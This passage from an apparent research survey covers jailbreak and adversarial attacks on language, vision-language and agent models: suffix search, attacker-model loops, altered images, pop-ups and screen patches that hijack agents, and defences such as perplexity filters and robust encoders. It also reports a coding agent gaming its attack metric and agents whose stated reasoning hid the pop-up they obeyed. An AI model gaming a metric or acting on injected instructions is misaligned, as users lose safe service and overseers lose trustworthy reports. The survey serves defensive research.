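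Zou and colleagues also gave a reason to be careful with the GPT-3.5 result. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and research on image models has found that attacks transfer unusually well between a model and other models trained to imitate it.

### How well transfer holds

Later work mostly supports that caution. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested GCG suffixes on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco did not, on average, raise the success rate on three models whose safety training used human or AI preferences. Suffixes built on either the 7B or the 13B version of Llama 2 didn't work on the other.

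Even the white-box results are uncertain. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, ran GCG on Llama 2 7B with a similar budget and counted successes on only 2% of requests. Part of the difference may come from the judge. Chao and colleagues compared several automatic judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 answers. The rule-based judge from Zou and colleagues' work wrongly counted 23% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. The judge that Chao and colleagues chose wrongly counted 7%, but missed 47% of real jailbreaks. The two experiments also used different requests, which may explain some of the gap.

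Recent evidence suggests that transfer depends mainly on how closely the models are related. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) took suffixes optimised on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and used them for prompt injection against seven others. They worked in 24% to 30% of cases on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, but in fewer than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best result outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that transfer also varied widely between individual suffixes and requests, and that suffixes transferred better from a model with stronger safety training to one with weaker safety training than the other way round.

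### Perplexity filters

Gibberish is easy to recognise, so an obvious defence is to block it. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 126 means that the model gave each token, on average, about a 1 in 126 chance. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested a filter that checks a prompt ten tokens at a time and blocks it if the perplexity of any stretch exceeds a threshold. The filter caught every GCG prompt, but it also blocked about 9% of ordinary instructions. When the researchers added perplexity to the attacker's loss, the attack stopped working before it could reliably pass the filter. They contrasted this with images, where attackers had routinely beaten detectors in this way.

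Weak attacks turned out to account for much of the difference. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) built a filter from counts of neighbouring token pairs in a trillion tokens of text, with a threshold that lets through 99.9% of normal writing. It then changed the attacks to consider only swaps that would pass the filter. Averaged over ten open models, GCG's success rate fell only from 28% to 24%, and that of a stronger method, random search, from 89% to 82%. A stricter threshold would presumably stop more attacks but also block more legitimate prompts.

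Other attackers avoid gibberish. *AutoDAN* (2023) describes a gradient search that builds readable suffixes with a perplexity of 12, against a median of 126 for normal user prompts. A filter would have to block over 90% of normal prompts to bring that attack's success rate below 60%. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google tested a perplexity filter on its Gemini models and found that it worked extremely well against unreadable attacks but poorly against readable ones. Code, web addresses and mathematics also have high perplexity, so these filters are a particular problem for programmers. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) concludes that perplexity filtering might help alongside other defences but is impractical alone.

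### Attacks that need no gradients

The methods that followed GCG differ mainly in how much of the model the attacker needs to see.

| Method | What the attacker needs | What happens at each step |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights and gradients | Test 512 shortlisted swaps and keep the best |
| Random search | Probability of the answer's first token | Change a few neighbouring suffix tokens at random, and keep the change if the probability of "Sure" rises |
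| Attacker model | The answer's text | A second language model reads the failed attempt and rewrites the prompt |
| Repeated sampling | The answer's text | Alter spelling and capitals at random and try again |
| Many-turn conversation | The answer's text | Begin harmlessly and approach the request over several messages |

Random search did better than the gradient in several comparisons. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, combined it with a handwritten template that sets rules for how the model must answer. On Llama 2 7B, the template alone succeeded on none of 50 requests, and adding random search raised this to 50%. Success reached 100% when they started the search on hard requests from suffixes that had worked on easy ones. They also reached 100% on a model adversarially trained against GCG, by switching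 to a template with an example of a harmful answer. Claude's interface did not reveal probabilities, but it let users write the start of the answer, so most Claude models required no search.

Chao and colleagues' method, PAIR, replaces the token search with a conversation between models. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker tries again using the conversation so far. They ran 30 conversations of up to three rounds for each request, for a maximum of 90 queries. On Vicuna 13B, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests, with about ten queries per success, while GCG succeeded on 56% after 256,000 queries. PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests on GPT-4, but only 4% on Llama 2 and 0% on Claude 2. PAIR prompts that worked on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4 27% of the time, compared with 4% for GCG's, possibly because PAIR's prompts are in ordinary language.

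TAP, from *Tree of Attacks* (2023), extends this to a tree of prompts. The attacker model writes several revisions of each prompt, and an evaluator discards the off-topic ones before they reach the target. The attacker then revises only the highest-scoring prompts that remain.

Repeated sampling needs the least ingenuity. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, shuffled letters, changed capitals at random and sent up to 10,000 versions of each request. At least one version succeeded for 89% of requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 versions the Claude figure was 41%. For many models the success rate after N tries roughly followed

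−log(success rate) = a · N⁻ᵇ

The two Claude figures imply that b is about 0.28, so if the trend continued, 100,000 tries would draw harmful answers to about 88% of requests. The researchers checked such forecasts by fitting the curve to 1,000 tries and predicting the result at 10,000. On text, the forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. When the researchers resent a prompt that had worked once, it produced another harmful answer only about 20% of the time, so a single test of a prompt is weak evidence of whether the model will refuse it.

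### Attacks that reasoning models run or design

PAIR's researchers wrote detailed instructions for their attacker model, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, need less guidance. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models the same instructions. Each then held ten-turn conversations with nine target models about 70 harmful requests. The attackers relied on flattery, made-up research projects and gradual escalation. For 97% of the requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score.

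The results behind that headline figure varied widely between models. Across all four attackers, the target DeepSeek-V3 gave a maximally harmful answer to 90% of the requests, and Claude 4 Sonnet to under 3%. The attacker DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of requests, while Qwen3 235B succeeded on 13%, largely because it kept explaining its strategy to the target. When the researchers sent the requests directly to the targets, no model gave a maximally harmful answer to more than about 4% of them.

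In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They first retrained the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples so that they would not refuse to attack. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test were better attackers, and success fell steeply once the target scored higher than the attacker. If this holds, human testers will find fewer jailbreaks by hand as models improve, and each new open model will threaten older systems still in use. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, so safety training matters as well as capability. Developers can also train attackers by reinforcement learning, which this study did not try.

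*Claudini* (2026) uses coding agents to design the search algorithm itself. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code of 33 existing attacks, including GCG, and a fixed computing budget, then let it propose, run and revise new attacks. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best existing method got 48% of 40 weapons-related requests past it, and the best new method got 80% past it. The agent developed other new algorithms by forcing small, unrelated models to output random tokens. These algorithms succeeded in every prompt injection test on a 70B model trained to resist such attacks, while the best older method succeeded in 82%.

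Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning published ideas. The agent did much worse when it started from GCG alone. In one run, after it ran out of real improvements, it began to game the metric by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and searching for random seeds that happened to score well. Its training score improved greatly, but the attacks were no better on new requests. All these algorithms need the target's weights, so they threaten open models more directly than closed ones.

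### Why safety training fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a vast range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower range, so it can handle some inputs that its safety training did not cover.

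They tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests. Asking GPT-4 to begin with an enthusiastic agreement got harmful answers to 22% of them, and asking it to begin with "Hello!" got 6%. Forbidding common refusal phrases got 25%, while reversing those rules got none. These comparisons are good evidence for competing objectives, because the control prompts had nearly the same form. The main evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from requests written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. These worked on GPT-4 34% of the time but on GPT-3.5 only 3%, mostly because the weaker model couldn't read them. Combining several such tricks worked on GPT-4 94% of the time.

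Both causes are consistent with GCG's success. Its loss favours an opening that makes refusal an unlikely continuation, and its odd suffixes are unlike anything in ordinary safety training. Both are also consistent with later results from agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o complied with 12% of harmful requests in a chat and 74% when it controlled a browser, with no jailbreak added. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes, because safety training on conversations may not have carried over to browsing, but the pressure to complete a task could also be stronger for an agent.

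Wei and colleagues also argued that scaling alone would not help and might make matters worse, since every new ability, like reading Base64, is a new way around safety training. This prediction about scale alone remains untested. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets are harder to break, which seems to count against it, but their attacks used ordinary persuasion rather than codes, and the more capable models had probably also had better safety training.

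The account does less to explain why some models are more vulnerable than others. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as a hypothesis and calls the specific reasons for failure insufficiently understood. Every chat model has competing objectives, yet Meade and colleagues found that GCG seldom worked on models with preference-based safety training and often worked on models that had only imitated safe answers. Resistance to GCG also does not show that training has resolved the conflict between objectives. Llama 2, on which GCG seldom worked in Meade and colleagues' tests, answered all 50 of Andriushchenko and colleagues' requests under a different search method.

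## Altered images that steer vision-language models

Attackers can target models that accept images with small, gradient-guided pixel changes, an older method that works very well on image classifiers. In 2023, two research groups used it to make chat models produce text that their safety training normally prevents.

### From pixels to the language model

Open vision-language models such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 have three main parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what it shows. A smaller network converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the user's text. In MiniGPT-4, a 224 by 224 pixel picture takes up as much of the language model's input as 32 text tokens.

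The image encoder is often CLIP. Its developers trained it alongside a text encoder on 400 million captioned pictures, so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that many vision-language models use CLIP or a variant of it with the weights unchanged, and so share its weaknesses.

A typed token selects one vector from a fixed table, but the vectors computed from a picture can vary continuously, and every step from the pixels to the probability of the answer has a useful gradient. The attacker can therefore keep GCG's loss, replace the suffix with a change to the picture, and minimise the loss directly by projected gradient descent. The attacker also has far more possible inputs to choose from. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) count about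 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible pictures of MiniGPT-4's input size, compared with at most 10¹²⁸ texts of 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) first tested text attacks. They used two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA, to find up to 30 tokens that would make a chat model output a short toxic phrase. Against Vicuna, the better method succeeded at most 8% of the time.

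Either Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak. To find out which, the researchers built test cases on GPT-2, a small older model, each with a working input they had already found by brute force. ARCA solved 11% of these cases, and only 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Because ARCA usually missed solutions known to exist, its failure against a model doesn't show that the model is safe.

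Carlini and colleagues then attacked through images, starting from random pixels and running at most 500 steps. Every attempt succeeded, on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. They set no real limit on the size of the change, but measured it when the attack succeeded. LLaVA needed a change only a fifth to a third as large as the other models did, despite their similar designs. They conjectured that a better text search would also work, and GCG, a text attack published later the same year, supported this.

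An attack in these experiments succeeded if a chosen toxic phrase appeared in the answer. Qi and colleagues wanted a single image that would jailbreak a model for many requests. They optimised the image to make 66 derogatory sentences more likely, then showed it to MiniGPT-4 with 40 other harmful requests and checked ten answers to each by hand. The table gives the share of harmful answers.

| Input added to the request | Attacks on social groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
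|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture of a panda | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Panda altered by up to 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Panda altered by up to 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Panda altered by up to 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Optimised picture, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text, 32 tokens | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

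MiniGPT-4's safety training was already weak, since the model complied with half of the requests about violence when given an unaltered image of a panda. But the attack increased compliance greatly, even on requests well outside the subject of the 66 sentences. Qi and colleagues compare the attack to prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a new task (here, behaving like a model with no safety training) by optimising its input without changing its weights.

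The text attack took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack and was less effective. On requests about violence, harmful answers were even rarer with the text attack than with the panda image. Qi and colleagues do not conclude that text is inherently safer, because better search methods might narrow the gap.

### Pixel noise, readable text and imitated embeddings

Optimised noise is only one way to attack through a picture. Two others need less knowledge of the model.

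| Attack | What the picture contains | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised pixels | A pattern computed from the model's gradients | The target's weights, or a substitute model from which the picture transfers |
| Readable text | Words that a person could also read | A model that can read text in pictures |
| Imitated embedding | A picture whose vectors resemble those of something else | The image encoder's weights, but not the language model's |

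FigStep is a readable-text attack that puts an unfinished list in a picture and asks the model to complete it. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tested it on six open models with 315 harmful requests. Depending on the model, 45% to 88% of the requests succeeded with FigStep, compared with 14% to 80% without an attack. On one LLaVA model, FigStep lowered the success rate from 80% to 48%. Its success elsewhere fits the idea of mismatched generalisation, because a model may have learned to refuse typed requests without learning to refuse the same words in a picture. FigStep needs a new picture for every request, but making one takes no optimisation.

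In an embedding attack, the attacker chooses a target and searches for a small change to a picture that brings its vector close to the target's. The CLIP encoder places pictures and sentences in the same vector space, so the target can be a sentence. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, call the results "adversarial illusions". A person sees a harmless picture, but the model connects it with an unrelated concept. The attack could affect many products at once. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, warn that an attack on a shared encoder such as CLIP carries over to the vision-language models and robots that rely on it.

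Audio is also a continuous input, and small changes to a waveform can mislead an audio encoder. Attackers can also hide instructions in sound. There is much less evidence on audio attacks than on image attacks. Jain and colleagues tabulate results for 65 studies, of which 58 involve images or video and nine involve audio.

### The dispute over transfer

Optimised images threaten closed models mainly if they transfer from the model they were optimised on. Qi and colleagues found some transfer when an image optimised on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of LLaVA's outputs with toxic content from 9% to 18%. An image optimised on LLaVA itself raised it to 52%.

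Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested on more than 40 open models whether images optimised to jailbreak one model also jailbreak others. The images always worked on the model they were optimised against, usually within 500 steps, but almost never on other models, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. Optimising one image against eight models at once took no more steps than attacking one, and the image worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

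Altered images generally transferred only between models that were near-copies of each other. When two models started from identical weights and one trained on additional data, an image built on the first raised the second's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model. Transfer disappeared when developers had trained the connecting network in a separate first stage, which suggests that transfer depends heavily on how visual information enters the language model. An image built to attack eight near-copies together transferred strongly to most of the others.

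Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the attacker had too much freedom. There are so many possible pictures that the search can always find one that exploits quirks of the models under attack, and adding seven more models hardly restricts the search. They suggested that transfer might require constraints on the picture, but did not claim that transfer was impossible.

Cui and colleagues later added such constraints and reported transfer from a single model, Qwen2-VL-7B. Their attack, UltraBreak, differs from the earlier ones in three ways:

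- At each step it shifts, rotates and rescales the picture at random, and it penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Patterns that survive this treatment look somewhat like letters.
- Its loss rewards answers close in meaning to the target, where earlier attacks demanded exact tokens. This makes the search less likely to get stuck.
- The text prompt also changes, and tells the model to list steps and to begin with a set phrase.

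The third change makes the headline results harder to interpret, but the researchers also tested the prompt without the picture. These are the success rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, for four models that the attack had not used:

| Model | No attack | New prompt only | New prompt and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
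| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA, the prompt accounted for nearly all of the effect. The picture clearly mattered on the other three models, including GLM-4.1V, which comes from a different family than the model used to build the picture. When Cui and colleagues removed the constraints on the picture, it still worked for 63% of requests on Qwen2-VL-7B, but for only 2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 9% on GLM-4.1V. This reproduces the failure that Schaeffer and colleagues reported and supports their explanation of it.

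Transfer to commercial models was weaker. On GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, the average success rate rose from 20% to 32%, on a set of requests that left out the most harmful ones. *Defense-to-Attack* (2025) reports higher success rates for perturbations built on open models, at 38% to 53% on Gemini across three benchmarks, while a plain attack stayed below 5%. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) trains an attacker model that rewrites both the picture and the text. It reports that this attacker works on new models without retraining, so the same picture does not have to work on every model.

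Transfer also depends on the attacker's goal. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) examines images that only degrade a model's captions and answers. These transferred well between models with related image encoders but poorly between others, even when the language model was the same. Degrading a caption may require only disturbing the encoder's output, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a particular effect later in the model.

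### Robust image encoders

If many models share an encoder, a developer can try to protect them all by making that encoder robust. Schlarmann and colleagues do this with a method called FARE, which retrains CLIP's image encoder to minimise

max over z within ε of x of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the new one, x is a clean image and z is an attacked version of it. The new encoder is trained to map z to the vector that the original encoder produces for x. This needs no labels, and because the vectors for clean images stay nearly the same, developers can swap in the new encoder without retraining the language model. Training the new encoder takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

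When LLaVA used the ordinary CLIP image encoder, its average score on four captioning and question-answering tests fell from 76.2 to 1.0 under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 4/255. With an encoder trained to resist changes of that size, it scored 65.0 on clean images and 26.3 under attack. With an encoder trained at 2/255, it scored 71.1 and 20.1, so developers can trade some robustness for accuracy on clean images. Only the encoders trained at 4/255 fully resisted attacks that made LLaVA output a message chosen by the attacker, such as an invitation to visit a link.

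Malik and colleagues retested FARE at 8/255. A single run of a PGD-style attack cut its captioning score from 87.6 to 39.0, and a stronger sequence of attacks cut it to 13.0. They argue that FARE can't become much more robust because it has to stay close to CLIP's original vectors. They instead started with an encoder whose developers had trained it from the outset on attacked pictures and captions from the web, then trained the rest of LLaVA around it. The table shows results under the stronger attack. Caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

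| Encoder and training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions right, clean | Questions right, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder trained on attacked web data | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, plus adversarial training of the rest | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Ordinary CLIP, plus adversarial training of the rest | 54.8 | 0 | 36.6% | 0% |

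As on CIFAR-10, training on much more data improved robustness, but accuracy on clean images still fell. The last row has no CIFAR-10 counterpart. Adversarially training the connecting network and language model made every result worse when the encoder was fragile, presumably because the later parts can't recover information the encoder has lost. Even when the encoder was robust, updating it during this stage lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. A robust classifier isn't necessarily a good starting point. An encoder adversarially trained only on ImageNet's labelled photographs scored 7.3 on captioning under attack, although it was also a smaller network.

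### Cleaning the picture first

Another defence, which takes less computation, alters each picture before the model processes it. Qi and colleagues tried adding noise and then using an image generator to restore a natural-looking picture. For their unlimited attack, this reduced the share of toxic outputs from 66% to between 31% and 34%, about the same as for an ordinary picture of a panda. It worked less well on the subtler 16/255 picture, reducing the share from 54% to between 38% and 50%. The test was static, because they had optimised all the adversarial pictures against the unprotected model.

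Malik and colleagues added random noise to images as a defence, then tested it with an attack that averages gradients over many noisy copies. This technique had broken randomised defences for image classifiers. Their defence kept much of its benefit, raising ordinary CLIP's scores to around those of robust encoders. But they say this result doesn't extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers, and they recommend the defence only where the attacker doesn't know how the user processes images.

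### Attacks without a pixel limit

The 8/255 limit on pixel changes makes sense when a third party wants to plant a picture that looks normal, for instance on a web page that someone else's assistant will read. But a user attempting a jailbreak can submit any picture, including pure noise. Malik and colleagues report that their robust models produced much less toxic text under white-box image jailbreaks at every strength they tried, without any training on jailbreaks. However, robustness to bounded noise does not, in principle, protect against a picture of a written request. A model that reads documents has to recognise those words correctly, so the defence must be in how it responds to them.

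Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train on a wider set of perturbations in *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*. Their attacker is an image-editing model trained by reinforcement learning to make a multimodal model answer questions about a scene wrongly. For example, it might add a canister beside a phone and a bottle, after which the model misjudges where the phone is. An edit that noticeably changes the objects in the question gets a reward of 0. Otherwise, the reward is 0.2 if the model still answers correctly and 1 if it answers wrongly twice in a row.

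The defending model then trains on the new edits, and the two take turns. Bao and colleagues keep only edits that the defender gets right between three and seven times out of ten, since easier or harder ones would teach it little. They report better robustness and fewer hallucinated objects than with training on fixed sets of adversarial pictures, which matches the lesson from CIFAR-10 that training should use fresh attacks. However, these gains are in perception. The defender's reward depends on correct answers about what a scene contains and does not teach the model when to refuse.

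## Attacks on agents that read screens and web pages

A vision-language model that misreads an altered picture gives a wrong answer, but an agent built on the same model can act on the mistake, for example by ordering the wrong item or deleting a file. Agents are also harder to attack, because the picture usually fills only a small part of the screen, other text on the page may contradict it, and the attack has to keep working through several steps of reasoning and clicking. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) measured how often attacks succeed under these conditions.

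### One altered picture on a web page

The agents work in VisualWebArena, a simulated environment with a classified-ads site, a shopping site and a forum. An honest user gives the agent an ordinary task. The attacker is another user of the site, such as a seller, who can change only their own listing. They can either add text or alter one picture, changing each colour value by at most 16/256 of its range. The picture covers less than 5% of the page's pixels.

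The researchers wrote 200 attack tasks. In some, the attacker tries to make the agent get a detail of an item wrong, such as its price or colour. In others, the attacker tries to make the agent take a particular action, such as adding the item to the basket or posting a comment. A program checks the agent's answer and the final state of the site to see whether the attack succeeded. Each test starts on the page with the attacker's listing, so the success rates apply to agents that have already reached that page.

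One attack goes from altered picture to wrong action as follows:

1. A seller chooses a sentence instructing the agent to pick this motorcycle, whatever else the user asked for.
2. The seller adjusts the photograph by projected gradient descent until an open captioner, a small model that describes pictures in words, outputs that sentence in place of a description.
3. A buyer's agent loads the page. Its captioner converts the photograph into the seller's sentence and passes it on with the screenshot.
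4. The agent's main language model, called the policy model because it chooses the actions, follows the sentence and returns the seller's motorcycle.

The buyer would see a normal photograph. The attack depends on the captioner's weights being public. Developers often added such captioners because they improved performance on ordinary tasks.

This attack reached its goal in 67% of tasks with GPT-4V as the policy model, the highest rate in the study, and in 31% with GPT-4o. The researchers' best guess is that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources.

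If the agent has no open captioner, the attacker can optimise the picture against several open CLIP encoders and hope that it also fools the agent's model. This worked in 19% of tasks when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and in 10% when it saw only the screenshot and the page's ordinary text. Plain text added to the listing worked in 40%, so a seller attacking a closed model would probably succeed more often by writing an instruction than by altering the picture. In a simplified test without other text on the page, the picture attack's success rose from 29% to 55% when the picture was twice as wide and the screenshot a quarter as wide, so agents that use phone screens may be more vulnerable.

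### Measuring influence between components

Wu and colleagues draw an agent as a graph. Each component, such as the captioner or the policy model, is a node, and each arrow, or edge, carries one component's output to the next. They give every edge e a weight:

λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)]

Here c is whatever passes along the edge in one run, and E is the average over runs. AdvIn(c) is 1 if a later component that followed c perfectly would carry out the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise. If 80% of captions contain the attacker's instruction and the policy model obeys half of those instructions, the edge leaving the captioner has a weight of 0.8 and the edge leaving the policy model has a weight of 0.4.

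Comparing the weights before and after a component shows how much hostile influence it blocks. In the attack on GPT-4o, the weight was 0.92 after the captioner and 0.31 after the policy model. The captioner passed on nearly all of this influence, and the policy model blocked about two-thirds of what reached it. Because a weight depends only on earlier components, researchers can reuse it when they change a later component.

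### When reflection and search help

Developers often add components that check the policy model's work. In a reflexion agent, an evaluator reads the record of an attempt and judges whether it achieved the user's goal. If not, the evaluator writes a note on what went wrong and the agent tries again, with one retry allowed in this study. In a tree search agent, the policy model proposes up to three actions, a value function scores them, and the agent takes the one with the highest score.

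Whether these additions help depends on whether the attack reaches them. The researchers tested this by giving each component either a clean or an attacked caption. The table shows the share of tasks in which GPT-4o agents carried out the attacker's goal.

| Components that receive the attacked caption | No checking | Evaluator and retry | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy model only | 31% | 25% | 26% |
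| Evaluator or value function only | – | 8% | 8% |
| Both | – | 36% | 38% |

With a clean evaluator, the agent's first attempt served the attacker and passed the check in 18% of tasks, and its second attempt did so in another 7%. When the attack also reached the evaluator, the first-attempt figure rose to 21%. The attacked evaluator also rejected some good attempts and wrote notes that pushed the agent towards the attacker's goal, which is how an agent with a clean policy model could still fail in 8% of tasks. Tree search has a similar weakness because it considers actions that the policy model rates as less likely, which gives an attacked value function more opportunities to select a harmful one.

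In a set of 200 tasks, a difference of five points is at most ten tasks, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain, although both additions show the same pattern. The bottom row is more realistic for an evaluator that views the same page through the same captioner. Carlini and Wagner found a similar result for image classifiers in 2017, when detectors failed against attacks designed to evade them.

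Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that a defence at one component cannot detect an attack routed through another. However, Wu and colleagues found that a clean evaluator caught some attacks that entered through the captioner.

Other defences had little effect or could be attacked themselves. Telling GPT-4o to ignore injected instructions and trust the pictures over the captions did not lower the attack's 31% success rate, and having a model paraphrase the captions lowered it only to 27.5%. Having GPT-4o describe every picture again and discarding captions that disagreed lowered it to nearly zero. But an attacker could target the new descriptions instead, and the graph gives an upper limit of 38% on that attack's success. The check also requires many extra model calls, because 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures.

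### Pop-ups that no person would click

An attack doesn't need to be subtle if nobody is watching the agent. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, placed conspicuous boxes on the screen. Each box contained a phrase echoing the user's request, an instruction to click at a given position, and a fake "OK" button. Across five models, agents clicked the box in 86% of the steps where it appeared and completed 47% fewer tasks than without it. They clicked blank boxes in under 4% of steps, so they were responding to the words.

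These figures assume that the attacker knows the user's request. When the attacker instead used another model to predict the request from the screen, the click rate fell from 93% to 54% for a desktop agent and from 62% to 8% for a web agent. An advertiser who buys space on a page would usually not know the request.

Some agents read a text version of the page alongside the screenshot, and an attacker can put the same message in both. Removing the message from the text version lowered the click rate of one such agent from 92% to 68%. Liu, Li and colleagues also found in *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* that attacks with a visual part worked far better than text-only attacks, which suggests that safety training on text does not fully carry over to screens.

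Zhang and colleagues found that telling a desktop agent to ignore pop-ups had no useful effect, but repeating a more specific warning at every step worked much better. An agent with this defence clicked on slightly reworded pop-ups in only 10.4% of steps, but it clicked at least once in 44% of tasks. Small risks add up in long tasks, so an independent 10.4% risk at each step would give a 42% chance of at least one click in five steps.

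In some successful attacks, the agent's written reasoning described a sensible next step without mentioning the pop-up, but the agent then followed the pop-up's instruction on where to click. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss these attacks.

### Patches hidden in wallpaper and posts

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) hid an attack in a desktop background or a social media post. The altered patch covers about a seventh of the screen, a larger area than in Wu and colleagues' study. The goal is also more demanding than in that study. To succeed, the attack must make the model output an entire short program chosen by the attacker, word for word. The agent's software runs whatever program the model outputs, so the agent doesn't need to be able to work out the harmful steps itself.

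An attacker cannot reuse the method for attacking a single picture unchanged, because two steps alter the screenshot before the model sees it. A separate program draws numbered boxes around buttons and other items, and another step resizes the image. The boxing program has no usable gradient, so the researchers kept the patch clear of the boxes. They replaced the resizing step with a smooth approximation.

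A patch optimised for one user request on one screen worked every time for that pair. With new requests on the same screen, it worked between 31% and 100% of the time, depending on the setting, but it never worked on a different layout. The researchers then optimised patches over 12 user requests and 12 screens, which took about 20,000 to 28,000 steps. These patches worked on new requests and new layouts every time when the model always chose its most likely next token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it sampled more freely. With a different program drawing the boxes around screen elements, success ranged from 40% to 98% in the first setting.

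One adversarial patch optimised jointly against three Llama vision models fooled all three more than 90% of the time, but it failed on a fourth Llama model left out of the optimisation. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that image jailbreaks rarely transfer, and it limits the threat mainly to agents built on known open models. Attackers could still profit even with a low success rate if millions of people used such agents.

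Aichberger and colleagues suggest a defence in which a checker receives only the user's request and the agent's next action. Because it gets no input from the screen, it would resemble the clean evaluator in Wu and colleagues' experiment. That evaluator still let many attacks through, so the checker might not be enough on its own.

### Diverted agents and completed attacks

Researchers may count both a click on a pop-up and a stolen file as successful attacks, though the outcomes are very different. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on copies of a forum and a code-sharing site, reports two rates to distinguish such outcomes. Its attacker can only write posts, comments or issues, as any user could. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) sets similar limits but connects the websites to a full desktop computer, where a forum comment could lead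 an agent to delete the user's files.

| Test | What the researchers count |
|---|---|
| Pop-ups | The agent clicks the box, after which nothing happens |
| Screen patches | The model outputs the attacker's program exactly |
| Wu and colleagues | The site's final state or the agent's answer matches the attacker's goal |
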